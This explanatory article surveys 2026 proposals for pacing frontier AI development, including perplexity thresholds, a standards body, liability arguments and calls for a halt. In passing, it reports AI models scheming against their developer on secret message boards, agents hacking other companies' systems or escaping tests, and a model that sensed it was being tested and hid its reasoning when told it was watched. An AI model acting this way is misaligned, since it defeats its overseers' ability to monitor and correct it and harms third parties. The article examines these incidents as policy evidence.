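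OpenAI tracks the logarithm of this number, also called cross-entropy loss. It is about 1.39 for the example and 0 for a perfect predictor. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* listed the scores at which OpenAI says new abilities appeared. The second column below shows these scores as perplexity, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

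| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with the score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | A run of answers to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further new abilities, which OpenAI expects but cannot name |

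Pachocki argues that most of a modern model's capabilities come from pretraining, and that later techniques such as reinforcement learning mainly bring them out. Tests of particular skills can find only what someone thought to test for, but measuring perplexity might reveal that a new capability is coming before anyone knows what it is. He expects this early warning to matter soon, because AI systems could help produce a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027", and he doubts that monitoring would advance as fast.

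The scores support a link between better prediction and new abilities, but they are much weaker evidence that any particular score is the right place to stop. They come from one company, which matched them to abilities after the fact, and Pachocki stressed that it had not been obvious in advance that these abilities would appear at these levels.

He also admits four weaknesses in the measure, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* set out:

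- Laboratories use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- Step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity.
- Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, because some text is unpredictable.

Perplexity scores are hard to compare because they depend on how each model splits text into tokens, as well as on the choice of text. If a second model treats the three tokens in the example as one long token and gives it a probability of 1/64, its perplexity is 64 instead of 4, although it predicted the passage equally well. Averaging over characters instead of tokens would correct for this, and a shared test set would make the scores more comparable still. OpenAI's published figures come from text in its internal code, according to The Vanguard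 USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), so outsiders cannot reproduce them.

It is hard to choose a limit because the lowest possible log-perplexity is unknown. If it were 0.60, the fall of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have closed about a fifth of the distance to that floor. Another fall of 0.08, from 0.76 to 0.68, would close half of the remaining distance. Pachocki expects smaller gains in the score to mean larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor, so a limit that looks slightly too loose could be far too loose.

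Perplexity's weakness as a measure of reasoning is probably the most serious one for a plan to control the pace of development. A developer could stop pretraining at the agreed score and keep making the model more capable through reinforcement learning, the stage OpenAI had thought dangerous enough to halt in August. Perplexity could still serve as a limit on pretraining, but the "other measurements" would have to cover every later stage.

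The industry's response was mixed. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, and Microsoft's AI chief objected that scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable. The first objection largely misses Pachocki's point, since he wants to use the score to predict new abilities, not to certify answers. He had already conceded the second. Amodei welcomed the metric as a step towards a common measure, but that falls well short of accepting a limit. Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date.

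### Limits on superintelligence

Eight days later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the proposal in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They restated Pachocki's plan in general terms, as two principles for shared standards: developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold, and the test for the first threshold should be whether people can still monitor the models.

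Their other principle, a new one, would set limits on how much more intelligent than people a superintelligence may become. Altman wrote the same day that these limits could rise "as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow", in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduced in full.

The reasoning is that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if people could not understand it. For example, a system might give excellent advice on running an economy, for reasons no economist can follow. People could benefit from taking the advice, but they could not judge it, and after enough such decisions they would be in charge only in name. If this is right, solving alignment would not be enough to justify going faster. This goes further than Amodei's argument, since he wants time mainly to get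 alignment and safeguards right. Not everyone in the industry accepts it. Lotz noted reports that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand over authority to superintelligent systems safely, though Amodei has rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI.

A ceiling on intelligence also differs from a limit on speed. The yearly rate limit that Altman and his co-founders suggested in 2023 would apply from the first day. Under a ceiling, each developer may move as fast as it likes until it reaches the ceiling, and must then wait until the ceiling rises. The first ceiling could slow development a lot or not at all, depending on where it is set. Perplexity would not be enough to decide where to set it, because it compares models with one another but not with humans.

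Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* noted that Altman and Brockman had not specified where the first limit would be, who would verify compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. It also noted that they rely on agreement among companies and give governments no specific role, whereas Amodei wants a law. OpenAI's statements over the year are inconsistent on this. In June its leaders wanted an international organisation, and in his November post Altman expected "society" to decide how much smarter than people AI should be. A standard that companies write among themselves differs from both, though it might come first.

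Altman and Brockman promised that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. This is their one promise that does not depend on others agreeing, though they think every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment. As with Anthropic's promise to stop if AI cannot be built safely, the company itself judges whether the condition has been met. OpenAI also began publishing its perplexity scores without waiting for others, although the scores are commercially valuable.

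### Google DeepMind's standards body

In July, Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed that a new American body test frontier models before companies release them. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he modelled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private regulator that the financial industry pays for and the US government oversees. Independent experts and representatives of open-source AI would sit on the board, and AI companies would provide most of the funding.

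The body would choose a set of benchmarks and classify any model that scored above certain thresholds as "Frontier-class", wherever it came from and whether or not anyone could download it. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for attempts to deceive people or get around safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. Models below the thresholds, such as those of most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

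A 30-day review need not slow anything. In the earlier example, a review of Model A that started on 2 March would end in time for the launch on 1 April, and the company's researchers could keep using the model in the meantime. Only a failed test would cause a delay, and it would delay the release. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, warned that if rules cover only public models, the most advanced capabilities could move into private systems, and "we may slow access without slowing the frontier."

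Hassabis also wrote that the system could be tightened if the situation became serious enough, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary", which would affect the research itself. This is a single clause in a long proposal that doesn't specify what would trigger a slowdown or how the body would enforce one, so it is better read as an option for later than as a request. But the proposal would give that option to an institution that already had staff, money and access to the models, which is close to what the July signatories wanted the US government to help create.

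The proposal was popular, perhaps partly because its first stage requires so little. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, were among those who praised it, Peers reports in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Hassabis told Axios that he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). In September he wrote that Amodei's essay "points towards the right path forward", but that the details still needed work.

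### Musk's endorsement

Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), posted "Dario is right" an hour after Amodei's September essay appeared. The post surprised people because, as Berkowitz noted, Musk had pointedly stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown, although he did sign the Future of Life Institute's letter in 2023. His September post is the least informative of that month's statements because it does not commit his company to any of the steps Amodei proposed.

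The table sets the requests side by side, with Amodei's plan for comparison.

| Who asked | What would slow | Who would decide | Must others join first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Nothing yet; automated AI research if the need arose | Left open; the US government would support the effort | Yes, internationally |
| Altman and Pachocki, June | Frontier development, when needed | An international organisation | Yes |
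| Pachocki, November | Training beyond an agreed capability limit | Developers, by agreement | Yes, though he also hoped for voluntary slowdowns |
| Altman and Brockman, November | Progress past each threshold, and past a ceiling relative to people | Developers' shared standards; "society" in Altman's post | Yes for the shared limits |
| Hassabis, July | Release, if a model fails; possibly development later | A standards body under federal oversight | No for voluntary review; yes for a slowdown |
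| Musk, September | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Amodei, September and November | Research use of new models, and frontier training | Congress and a public agency, then governments together | No for evaluators and Anthropic's own 14-day wait; yes for wider pacing |

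## The case for safeguards without a slower pace

Within days of Amodei's September essay, executives at other companies and people in the US government answered that developers can make AI safe without slowing the whole field. They disagreed about what would keep it safe. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia think customers and courts already give developers enough reason to be careful. Mustafa Suleyman and Satya Nadella of Microsoft want common rules, which Suleyman does not think need to slow development. The presidential advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, do not want the government to slow anyone down. Sacks and Kratsios add that a company worried about its own models is free to stop.

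### Markets and liability

Zuckerberg answered Amodei on 15 September in a post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Zuckerberg counters call to slow AI, says labs have incentive for safety*. He wrote that every lab has an incentive to train its models at a safe pace and can do so alone. He argued that people will not want agents that ignore their instructions, so "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind," and that a lab whose model does damage also faces liability. He added that Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety and brought in independent evaluators without asking anyone else to do so first.

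None of this rules out a slow pace, because Zuckerberg objects to making the pace a joint decision. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that alignment "can be the gating factor for scaling" as the company nears the frontier, according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. If Meta held to that, the policy would be a conditional stop. Zuckerberg also committed most of Meta's computing power to serving people rather than racing towards recursive self-improvement, though he gave no exact share. Meta's independent board will be able to approve safety criteria for releasing models, Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported, but that power does not cover training.

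In an August essay, Zuckerberg had given another reason for confidence, arguing that people and institutions with competing interests keep one another in check. He therefore wants everyone to have superintelligence. Platformer objected that he was redefining AI safety as a question of who holds power instead of whether people can control the systems. It pointed to revelations that OpenAI's models had schemed against the company for months on secret message boards, which made control more than a theoretical worry. The objection is mostly right, since giving a technology to more people does not mean any of them knows how to control it. But they might at least be able to defend themselves better against somebody else's runaway agent.

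Huang spoke at Dreamforce, a conference held by the software company Salesforce, on the day of Zuckerberg's post. "We don't need any new laws," he said (Stanciuc, 2026, *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). He called safety an engineering problem and the choice between speed and safety a false one. He said companies should move as fast as they can, but pause if a product isn't ready or they sense that they are losing control of it (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Safety Is "An Engineering Problem"*).

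He explained this more fully to the New York Times podcaster Ezra Klein a week later. Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, summarised his view that the Hugging Face incident involved two engineering problems, containment and alignment. Containment means sealing agents off while testing them, and Huang described alignment as telling software which ways of reaching its objective are off limits. According to a Chinese account of the interview by 董, *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, he argued that an unsafe technology is not an advanced one, and that alignment and evaluation are part of advancing the technology.

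Huang is stricter than his Dreamforce remark suggests. He told Klein that if the labs really could not contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down." He supports outside safety auditors. CNA's *AI firms should not get regulatory waivers, Nvidia CEO says on podcast* reported that he would also add any missing rules for particular products, such as self-driving taxis. But he opposes a general law on AI safety.

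One of Huang's recommendations could slow development a great deal. He said that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification and 20% into design, while most AI labs put 80% into capability, and he expects the labs' balance to flip. If a lab did this on a fixed budget, its capability work would fall by three quarters. Huang probably has a bigger budget in mind, because he also said that computing power for evaluation could grow tenfold. A lab that now spends 80 units on capability and 20 on evaluation would then spend 80 on capability and 200 on evaluation. Evaluation would take up 71% of the total and capability work would not slow down, but the lab would need 2.8 times as much computing power, much of which Nvidia would sell.

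### Shared rules at full speed

Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, told CNN on 20 September that regulation means "creating shared norms and standards to increase safety" and "shouldn't have to slow us down," NDTV Profit reported. He also rejected China's progress as an excuse for doing nothing. Earlier that week, his team had published a code of conduct for Microsoft's own AI development, meant to keep humans in control of future systems. Suleyman thinks every developer should keep its models' goals within such a code. Limiting a model's goals does not obviously restrict how soon a company may train the next model.

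According to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, Nadella said that safety problems and hacking worry both the United States and China, so developers everywhere should want common safety standards.

Shared rules could add little delay. Evaluators can monitor a model during training, and a developer can prepare a launch while someone else tests the model. A common set of tests also means that each company doesn't have to invent its own. Accidents cause delays too. The Hugging Face incident interrupted OpenAI's training and helped delay Astra, so a rule that prevented it might have saved more time than it took.

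Safeguards are harder to adopt without slowing development when they give someone the power to refuse approval. Sacks raised this objection in August to the standards body Hassabis had proposed, calling it a "DMV for AI," after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a piece sympathetic to Sacks, quotes him as predicting that models would have to wait to be tested and that this would "slow us down horribly." He pointed out that federal regulators can take years to approve new drugs and aircraft.

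Even a small shortage of examiners would cause the queue he fears. Suppose the body can examine three models at a time, for 30 days each, or about 36 a year. If developers submit 40, about four will be waiting at the end of the year, and a model submitted then will wait more than a month for its review to start. More examiners would solve this, as would a deadline after which a developer may release the model anyway. Neither would prevent a delay when a model fails. A mandatory test avoids delaying a release only if developers can fix whatever it finds before the planned launch, so whether Suleyman's "shouldn't have to" holds depends on how often they can.

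### A worried company can stop itself

Sacks was the White House's AI and crypto czar until earlier in 2026 and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In a post on 13 September, he told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces the post.

"You guys are the frontier," he wrote, adding that by their own account their lead was widening. If that is true, they have room to slow down. He did not claim to know whether their unreleased models were dangerous, but said he would support a decision to be responsible. He also thought slowing down was good business, because a damaging cyberattack would expose them to huge liability and customers prefer predictable models to raw power. So in his view they could slow down without an antitrust exemption, an approval process or evaluators to police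 rivals, who were already behind. A voluntary slowdown would earn them goodwill and allow a calmer discussion of regulation. If they refused, he would conclude that they had wanted regulation favourable to themselves all along.

The last step is weak because a company can sincerely believe that slowing down would help if every company did it but not if only one did, as Favaro and Clark wrote in June. The remark about approval also does not match Amodei's later proposals well. Sacks accused the companies of wanting a process that "supersedes product liability," but the November principles leave liability law in force. Sacks may have had other companies in mind. CNA noted that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said AI firms asked for liability shields, though he did not name the firms.

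Sacks's position in September is also hard to reconcile with his June argument that a drug-style approval system for AI could make the United States lose the race with China. He said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts," according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*. A voluntary one-month pause by Anthropic and OpenAI would shorten that lead as much as a one-month delay imposed by the government. Sacks could answer that a company would pause only for a model it had reason to fear, whereas an approval system would delay every model. He also seems to expect few models that would warrant a pause. In June he said he was open to evidence of a real problem but saw very little, and in September he said the fear of AI was "becoming a panic," according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is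 safe*.

Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the same suggestion on Fox News a week after Sacks. If a company believes its technology is unsafe, he said, "you can just stop it." He prefers rules for particular uses and industries to a single rule for all AI. According to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司* (2026), he said the government already had enough tools for such problems and had used them before. His position leaves some room for the government to step in.

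Johnson opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States, according to KIOS's *Trump warns against slowing down AI*. He also warned against Congress rushing into "some sort of emergency session" to regulate AI, and wanted technology companies to take the lead in making it safer. His worry about a hasty law would apply even if China were no threat.

All three men leave the decision to slow down with the developer. That works if the company with the dangerous model is also the one that worries about it. A careless company, or one that has misjudged its model, won't choose to stop, and safety then depends on whether the consequences of carelessness are serious enough for the company.

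### Whether the developer pays for the harm

In principle, liability can make a company careful even if no one in government understands its technology. A developer that has to pay for the damage its models do will take any precaution that costs less than the damage it expects to prevent, and it knows its own models better than a regulator does. The incentive also grows as models become more dangerous. A company can be liable for negligence in a test as well as for products it sells. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* reported that Huang told Klein a lab whose experiments escaped and did damage could face civil or even criminal liability.

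But a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion, its next model has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage, and a delay costing $10 billion would remove that chance.

| | Expected loss without the delay | Cost of the delay | Worth delaying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 1% of $2 trillion = $20 billion | $10 billion | Yes |
| The developer | 1% of $500 billion = $5 billion | $10 billion | No |

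The developer goes ahead, although the delay would prevent expected damage worth twice what the delay costs. Its calculation would not change if the possible damage were $20 trillion, because liability gives a company no reason to take more care as the possible damage grows beyond what the company is worth.

The numbers are invented, but the problem could arise with real companies. Amodei put the possible damage from a hijacked internet at hundreds of billions of dollars, and Tom's Hardware described the leading labs as likely worth hundreds of billions. An accident on that scale would also destroy much of the company's value, so the victims could recover less than the company was worth before the accident.

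Defenders of liability can reply that people do not treat ruin as just another expense. Executives stand to lose their careers and reputations, and perhaps go to prison if they have broken the criminal law. In the example, the company would choose the delay if its leaders regarded its destruction as at least twice as bad as losing $500 billion, which is quite plausible. Compulsory insurance could cover some of what the company cannot pay, and insurers would have a reason to inspect its safeguards. However, this would require a new law, and insurers can also run out of money.

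Harm to people who aren't customers is a problem for Zuckerberg's argument that people will reject agents that don't do what they ask. If someone asks an agent to break into another company's network and it succeeds, the user is satisfied, and the victim has no business to take away from the developer. Honest mistakes can also harm mostly outsiders. Webtekno's *NVIDIA CEO'su Jensen Huang'dan Tepki Gören Açıklama*, a Turkish article critical of Huang, pointed to the faulty software from the security firm CrowdStrike that stopped flights around the world in 2024. CrowdStrike's business depends on reliability and its customers had reason to demand it, but that did not protect the passengers.

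The defenders have a good answer here, because liability law can protect people who never bought the product. A pedestrian, for example, can sue over a car with defective brakes. The law is also getting stricter in some places. From 9 December 2026, the European Union treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Under strict liability, a victim has to show that a defective product caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless.

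Victims still have to find out whose model harmed them, prove it, and decide that a lawsuit is worthwhile. Those steps are easier for a large company than for thousands of people who each lost a little. An agent that escapes from an internal test also may not count as a product, and then its victims would still have to prove negligence.

Meta's record supports both sides. Weeks before Zuckerberg's post, the company agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by US states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children, as Thomas reported for Reuters. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement shows that liability can be expensive even for one of the world's richest companies. But it came many years after both services started, and if the states were right, the prospect of paying had not protected children in the meantime.

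### Whether developers can fix faults in use

Huang compares today's AI agents to the early consumer internet, when clicking on a website could give a computer a virus. Browser makers learned to isolate each site from the rest of the machine, and he wants agents isolated the same way. He thinks stronger containment and monitoring could have prevented every incident so far, and says the industry should accept no incidents, according to Nolan (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants 'no incidents' of AI cybersecurity*.

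If he is right that the incidents were avoidable, the companies had a fix and failed to use it, despite the incentives Zuckerberg lists. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed that their agents hacked into other companies' systems. Zuckerberg published his August essay only days after a Meta model had done so, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. Defenders can fairly say that companies learn from their first accidents. If so, such incidents should become rarer as models improve, and outsiders can check whether they do.

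The comparison with browsers has limits. A malicious website does what its author wrote, but an agent can look for a way out while it is running. People also want agents that can read their email, change their code and spend their money, and the more access an agent has, the more damage it can do without escaping.

Someone also has to notice a fault in time to fix it. The scheming that Platformer mentioned had gone on for months. If a developer takes six months to find a serious fault and trains a new model every four months, it will finish the next model before anyone knows what was wrong with the last one. Finding and fixing faults in use therefore depends on the pace of development, although Huang presents it as a reason not to worry about pace.

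A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights, or parameters. Meta announced in August that it was publishing the weights of a model called Muse Glimmer so that anyone could run it. A developer can correct a model on its own servers overnight, but if it publishes a corrected version of an open model, it cannot make people delete the old one.

### What delay costs

The argument from lost benefits does not depend on confidence in markets. If Amodei is right about the diseases AI could cure, a slowdown would also harm people, and the harm would be permanent for those who died before a cure arrived.

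Suppose AI leads to treatments that save a million lives a year, and a slowdown delays them all by six weeks, the length of Anthropic's postponement in November. About 115,000 people would die who would otherwise have lived. Whether the delay is justified depends on how much it reduces the danger from AI. If it doesn't reduce the danger at all, those deaths have no benefit. If the danger is a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people, the delay saves more lives than it loses, on average, once it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by a little over one in a thousand.

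The calculation probably overstates the harm of a short slowdown. Doctors and scientists can keep using existing models, and a new drug still has to go through trials in patients, which a more capable model may not shorten. A six-week delay in training would therefore not necessarily delay a cure by six weeks. However, a slowdown may hold up models that reduce the danger, such as those that find security flaws before attackers do.

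Altman has made a similar argument about AI already in use. He told Vanity Fair that the world may have to accept "some bad things happening," including major hacks and scams, because people will do "orders of magnitude" more good than harm with AI, as Nolan reported. Huang, by contrast, says he would accept no incidents at all. A society can recover from the harms Altman mentions, so it makes sense to weigh them against the total good, but a permanent loss of control would also end the benefits that were supposed to make up for it.

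## The case against letting the companies set the pace

Zuckerberg, Huang and Sacks would let each developer choose its own speed. Amodei wants a law, but he would have the leading companies coordinate among themselves until there is one. Both approaches leave the companies in charge for now, and critics object to that for different reasons. Some take the danger at least as seriously as Amodei does and find his plan far too weak. Others doubt the danger and suspect that the plan would mainly help Anthropic. Several scholars and former officials accept that AI is risky but do not want the industry to govern itself, however sincere its leaders are.

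### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic a few days before Amodei published his September essay. He had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives," as Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported. He also wrote that many executives try to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His argument runs roughly as follows:

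1. AI systems will soon be superhuman, and nobody understands them well enough to know that they will be safe.
2. Researchers see the danger but carry on, because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop.
3. A company under that pressure will eventually skip steps in its oversight.
4. So private companies should not make this decision alone. They need to coordinate, and preventing a global race may take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities."

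Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure, but he did not call it fake, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*.

The first premise got support from inside Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. That number is a personal estimate. His view of Anthropic's own work is more useful because he is in a position to know. He believes the company is trying its best but does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

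James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center, writing for Blaze Media (2026), wanted Coxon to specify which decisions had endangered people and what evidence established the danger. The request is fair, and Coxon's answer seems to be that he knows of no such decision at Anthropic. His third premise is therefore a prediction about what companies will do as the race gets closer, which a resignation cannot confirm.

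OpenAI's release of Astra is better evidence against letting the companies set the pace. Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that someone was reading its chain of thought. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. This shows a company going ahead on inconclusive tests, though it doesn't show that Astra was dangerous. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has also allowed it to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

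### The case for a binding halt

The people who want to stop AI development differ on how long the stop should last. Coxon spoke of a temporary ban. Mowshowitz reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody built it in 2027.

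Mowshowitz gave the broader argument in *Being Against Handoverism*. Handoverism is the idea of letting AI systems take charge. He thinks every plan for building superintelligence either amounts to that or is at least as likely to fail, and the only alternative he knows of is not building it. The researcher Boaz Barak proposes that people use AI monitoring to stay in control and aligned AIs to stay ahead of misaligned ones. Mowshowitz replies that even this would require a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set one.

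The case for a halt rests on three premises: nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, a mistake could be permanent, and competition keeps each company going even when its own staff are afraid. If all three are true, companies should stop short of superintelligence until somebody knows how to build it safely, and a government has to make them stop because they will not keep a voluntary promise.

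Amodei rejects the first premise. In the November essay, he argues against imagining AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because the right choices can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But Amodei shows only that choices change the size of the risk, not that anyone knows which choices would make it small for superintelligence. Hubinger's remark suggests that Anthropic does not know.

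Amodei told CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* that he objects to a complete ban on AI for the same reasons he objects to a pause, namely lost cures and authoritarian rivals. The point about cures is weaker against a halt on new capabilities than against a ban. Rodriguez notes that developers could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people could keep using today's models, which she thinks could transform medicine on their own. Some cures may need better models, though nobody knows how many.

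Amodei's proposed law is closer to a halt than this exchange suggests. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, he wants the government to be able to block the internal training and deployment of a frontier model, as well as its commercial release, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. A government with that power could stop frontier development altogether. His proposal differs from a halt when nobody can tell whether a model is safe. It would let a company go ahead unless the government finds an unacceptable risk, whereas a halt would stop the company until someone has shown that the model is safe. If evaluators could not reach a verdict, as in Astra's tests, the company could proceed under his law but not under a halt.

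There are positions in between. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level. If lawmakers set a distant date for building such AIs, the rule would effectively halt development above that level without restricting anything below it.

### Evaluators without authority

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei means what he writes but still should not have so much power. He mainly criticizes the plan for embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors inside banks, and Karpf answers that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them and threatens draconian fines. An evaluator invited by the company has no similar backing.

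Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators with the same skills earn $80,000, he expects them to eventually apply to work there. If they earn as much as Anthropic's staff, he expects the money to come from funders who are also deeply invested in the company. He concludes that they would not be independent either way, and compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse.

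Mowshowitz also objects on thezvi that, since the evaluators started work, companies have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. An evaluator may therefore miss a problem that an honest employee would have seen.

So far, though, the evaluators have reported unwelcome findings. METR published an account of the Hugging Face attack that embarrassed OpenAI, and Astra's testers told the company what it presumably did not want to hear. But the evaluators had no power to make OpenAI wait. Their lack of authority looks like the more urgent problem for now, although Karpf's worry could prove right later, as more evaluators take jobs at the companies they used to assess.

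Other critics want that authority to come from public institutions. In *Slippery slop*, Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, compares the AI companies to Meta, which she believes began its own oversight initiatives around 2018 to forestall government scrutiny. She wants officials to enforce existing law against AI executives immediately, and Congress to consider mandatory testing, independent supervision and breaking up the largest companies. Gabriela Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, welcomes the call to slow down but asks who would select the evaluators. She thinks companies that profit from AI should not be the only ones deciding how much risk society accepts, and she makes the same complaint about Hassabis's standards body. Tom Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, also wants to ensure that the labs' decisions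 serve the public interest.

Amodei agrees with more of this than his critics acknowledge. His September essay called on governments to require embedded evaluators at the other companies, although Karpf later wrote that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. Fortune recalled that when an interviewer asked Amodei in 2025 who had elected him and Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." He told CBS News that he was uncomfortable with a private company building this technology and would accept some form of joint oversight by democratic governments, though he feared that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a company could. In November he warned against relying on self-regulation alone.

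Amodei gave that warning because, as Stanton reported, he thinks a single defector could endanger the public even if Anthropic and most of its rivals behaved safely. Karpf still disagrees with him about the careful companies, because he expects commercial pressure to warp their good intentions. A law can impose the best companies' practices on the rest, which would address Amodei's concern. If Karpf is right, the government also needs inspectors whom the companies neither pay nor train, and it would have to compete with $400,000 starting salaries to hire them.

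### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

On 14 September, Vice President JD Vance told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about so many frontier companies begging the government to regulate them. The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* quotes him as saying, "It feels a little bit to me like a bit of a Trojan horse." Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express cited the economist George Stigler, who argued decades earlier that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation mainly for its own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture.

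Eric Miller, a technology adviser, applied the idea to Anthropic in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He argues that a company like Anthropic can afford costly safety tests and compliance paperwork, but a ten-person start-up cannot. A power to block models, he says, would also suppress open-source ones, which small firms rely on because they cannot train their own. He concludes that the rules would work as barriers to entry. Czerniawski adds that large firms find it easier to influence common standards.

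Amodei replied in August, after Sacks had made the same charge. He said Anthropic tries very hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage, according to Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* Many of the rules Anthropic has favoured apply only to the most advanced models, or exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget. Amodei also wants to leave room for open-weight models.

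An exemption would spare the ten-person start-up in Miller's example, but only until the company outgrew it. Suppose compliance costs $50 million a year and the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. A company that reached the threshold would spend a tenth of its revenue on compliance. Kahn put Anthropic's annual revenue rate in August at $65 billion, so Anthropic would spend less than 0.1%.

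| Company | Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | With the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | $20 million | 250% | 0% |
| Growing challenger | $600 million | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 0.08% | 0.08% |

The start-up escapes the fee, but the share of revenue the challenger pays is still about a hundred times Anthropic's. A fee that rose with revenue would fix this. Critics who suspect regulatory capture could reasonably ask whether Anthropic would support one.

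The risk of capture also depends on the form of the rule, because a limit on the rate of progress protects whoever is ahead, while a ceiling on capability lets challengers catch up. Suppose a leader has a capability score of 100 and gains 10 points a year, while a challenger at 80 gains 20. Without any rule, the challenger catches up in two years. If the law limits everyone to 10 points a year, the challenger stays 20 points behind for as long as the limit lasts. If the law instead sets a ceiling of 110, the leader has to stop after one year and the challenger draws level six months later. Amodei has asked for a limit on the rate, which suits Anthropic, though that does not prove he chose it for that reason.

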